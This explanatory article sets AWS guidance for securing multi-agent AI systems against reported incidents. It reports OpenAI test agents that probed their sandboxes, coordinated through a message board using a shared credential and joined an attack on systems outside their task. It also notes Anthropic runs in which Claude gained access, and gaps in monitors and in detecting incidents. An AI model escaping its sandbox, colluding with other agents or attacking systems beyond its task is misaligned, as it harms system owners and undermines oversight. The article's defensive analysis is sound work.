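NIST, the US standards agency, advised in its 2020 guidance on zero trust architecture that nobody should trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. That guidance was written for ordinary computer systems, but AWS now gives the same advice for agents. In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published MAESTRO, a method for identifying threats to an agent system layer by layer, from the underlying model to the wider group of agents. A team could use MAESTRO to decide which checks it needs, then look to AWS for ways to build them.

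AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* recommends signing messages because encrypting a connection protects them only in transit. Someone with access to a queue could change a message waiting there, and a signature on the message itself would reveal the change. Signatures would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, because their messages really did come from each other.

Giving each agent its own identity would probably have helped OpenAI more. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* warns that shared keys make impersonation easier, and many of OpenAI's research workloads used one shared credential for the package service. With separate credentials, responders could have traced each message to the agent that wrote it and cut off only that agent. But following this one item of the guidance was not enough. OpenAI removed the shared credential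 from new workloads in early July, and agents had a new board running by July 8.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is software that stops calling a component after repeated failures. AWS recommends combining it with a small number of retries and a growing delay between them. Suppose the database agent in the hiring example stops responding:

1. The orchestrator's software tries again after 1 second, then after 2 and 4 seconds.
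2. After the third failed retry, the breaker opens, and the software makes no more calls to the database agent.
3. The software moves the run to a quarantine path, where someone can examine it, and raises an alert.

The breaker prevents one broken agent from tying up the others, but it does not stop a loop in which every call succeeds. If the orchestrator requests the same applications forty times and receives them each time, the breaker has no failures to count, so the company needs a separate limit on the number of calls.

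A limit on failed attempts might have shortened the OpenAI incident. OpenAI found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the board, so ending runs after many failures would have removed some agents before they found the others. This, too, is an inference. But the limit would have spoiled part of the test, because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do with a lot of time.

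### Priorities in the guidance

AWS rates the risk of neglecting logs or message signatures as high, and the risk of neglecting tracing or monitoring for unusual coordination as medium. Its maturity scale adds coordination metrics only at the fourth of five levels, after signatures and circuit breakers. This order seems sensible for most companies, since a monitor is of little use without logs. Coordination monitoring should come much earlier for agents that are supposed to work alone, because coordination is easy to define in that setting and was the clearest sign of trouble in OpenAI's case.

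AWS's *Securing multi-agent agentic AI systems* calls traditional tools for checking source code "largely ineffective" for the reasoning of language models. This is right about what a model will write, but too pessimistic if applied to the code around the model, where APSIS finds bugs without predicting the model's answers. AWS also advises companies to keep testing agents after deployment, because new models, prompts and tools can all change their behaviour. This advice fits the incidents better. Anthropic's test environments differed from their description for months, so a check before every run would have had many chances to find the difference.

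All this guidance consists of expert recommendations. AWS also sells many of the services it recommends, and none of its pages reports how much a control reduces attacks. The experiments with SEAgent and multi-CaMeL are much narrower, but they do measure this.

### What case reports leave out

A company deciding whether to buy a monitor cannot learn from the OpenAI reports how often agents go wrong. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests, according to Wijk and colleagues, who selected their transcripts by searching for signs of the message board or the attack and so have no sample of the agents that never found the board. The share of agents on the board that joined the attack is also a poor guide to agents elsewhere, because impossible tasks and requests from other agents had already influenced this group.

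Anthropic's review found six such runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and may have missed others. The total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained access, but Anthropic does not report how many had a live connection. If only a few hundred did, the rate among those would be far higher. At the reported rate, a monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have raised about 141 false alarms for six real ones.

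Published accounts cover only detected incidents, and there are reasons to expect that others went undetected. Hugging Face found its intruder, but at least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's cases had not detected theirs. Companies also choose what to publish. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the independent report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the dates of the early warnings come only from OpenAI's own account. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a wider inquiry that would also establish which safeguards were active and whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months.

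The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody reran the July tests with separate credentials, or with a rule against messages between agents, to see whether the attack would still happen. OpenAI has come closest by testing its production safeguards on ExploitGym after the incident. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. But this comparison changes the instructions and the software together, and it leaves out the message board, where agents received requests from hundreds of others.
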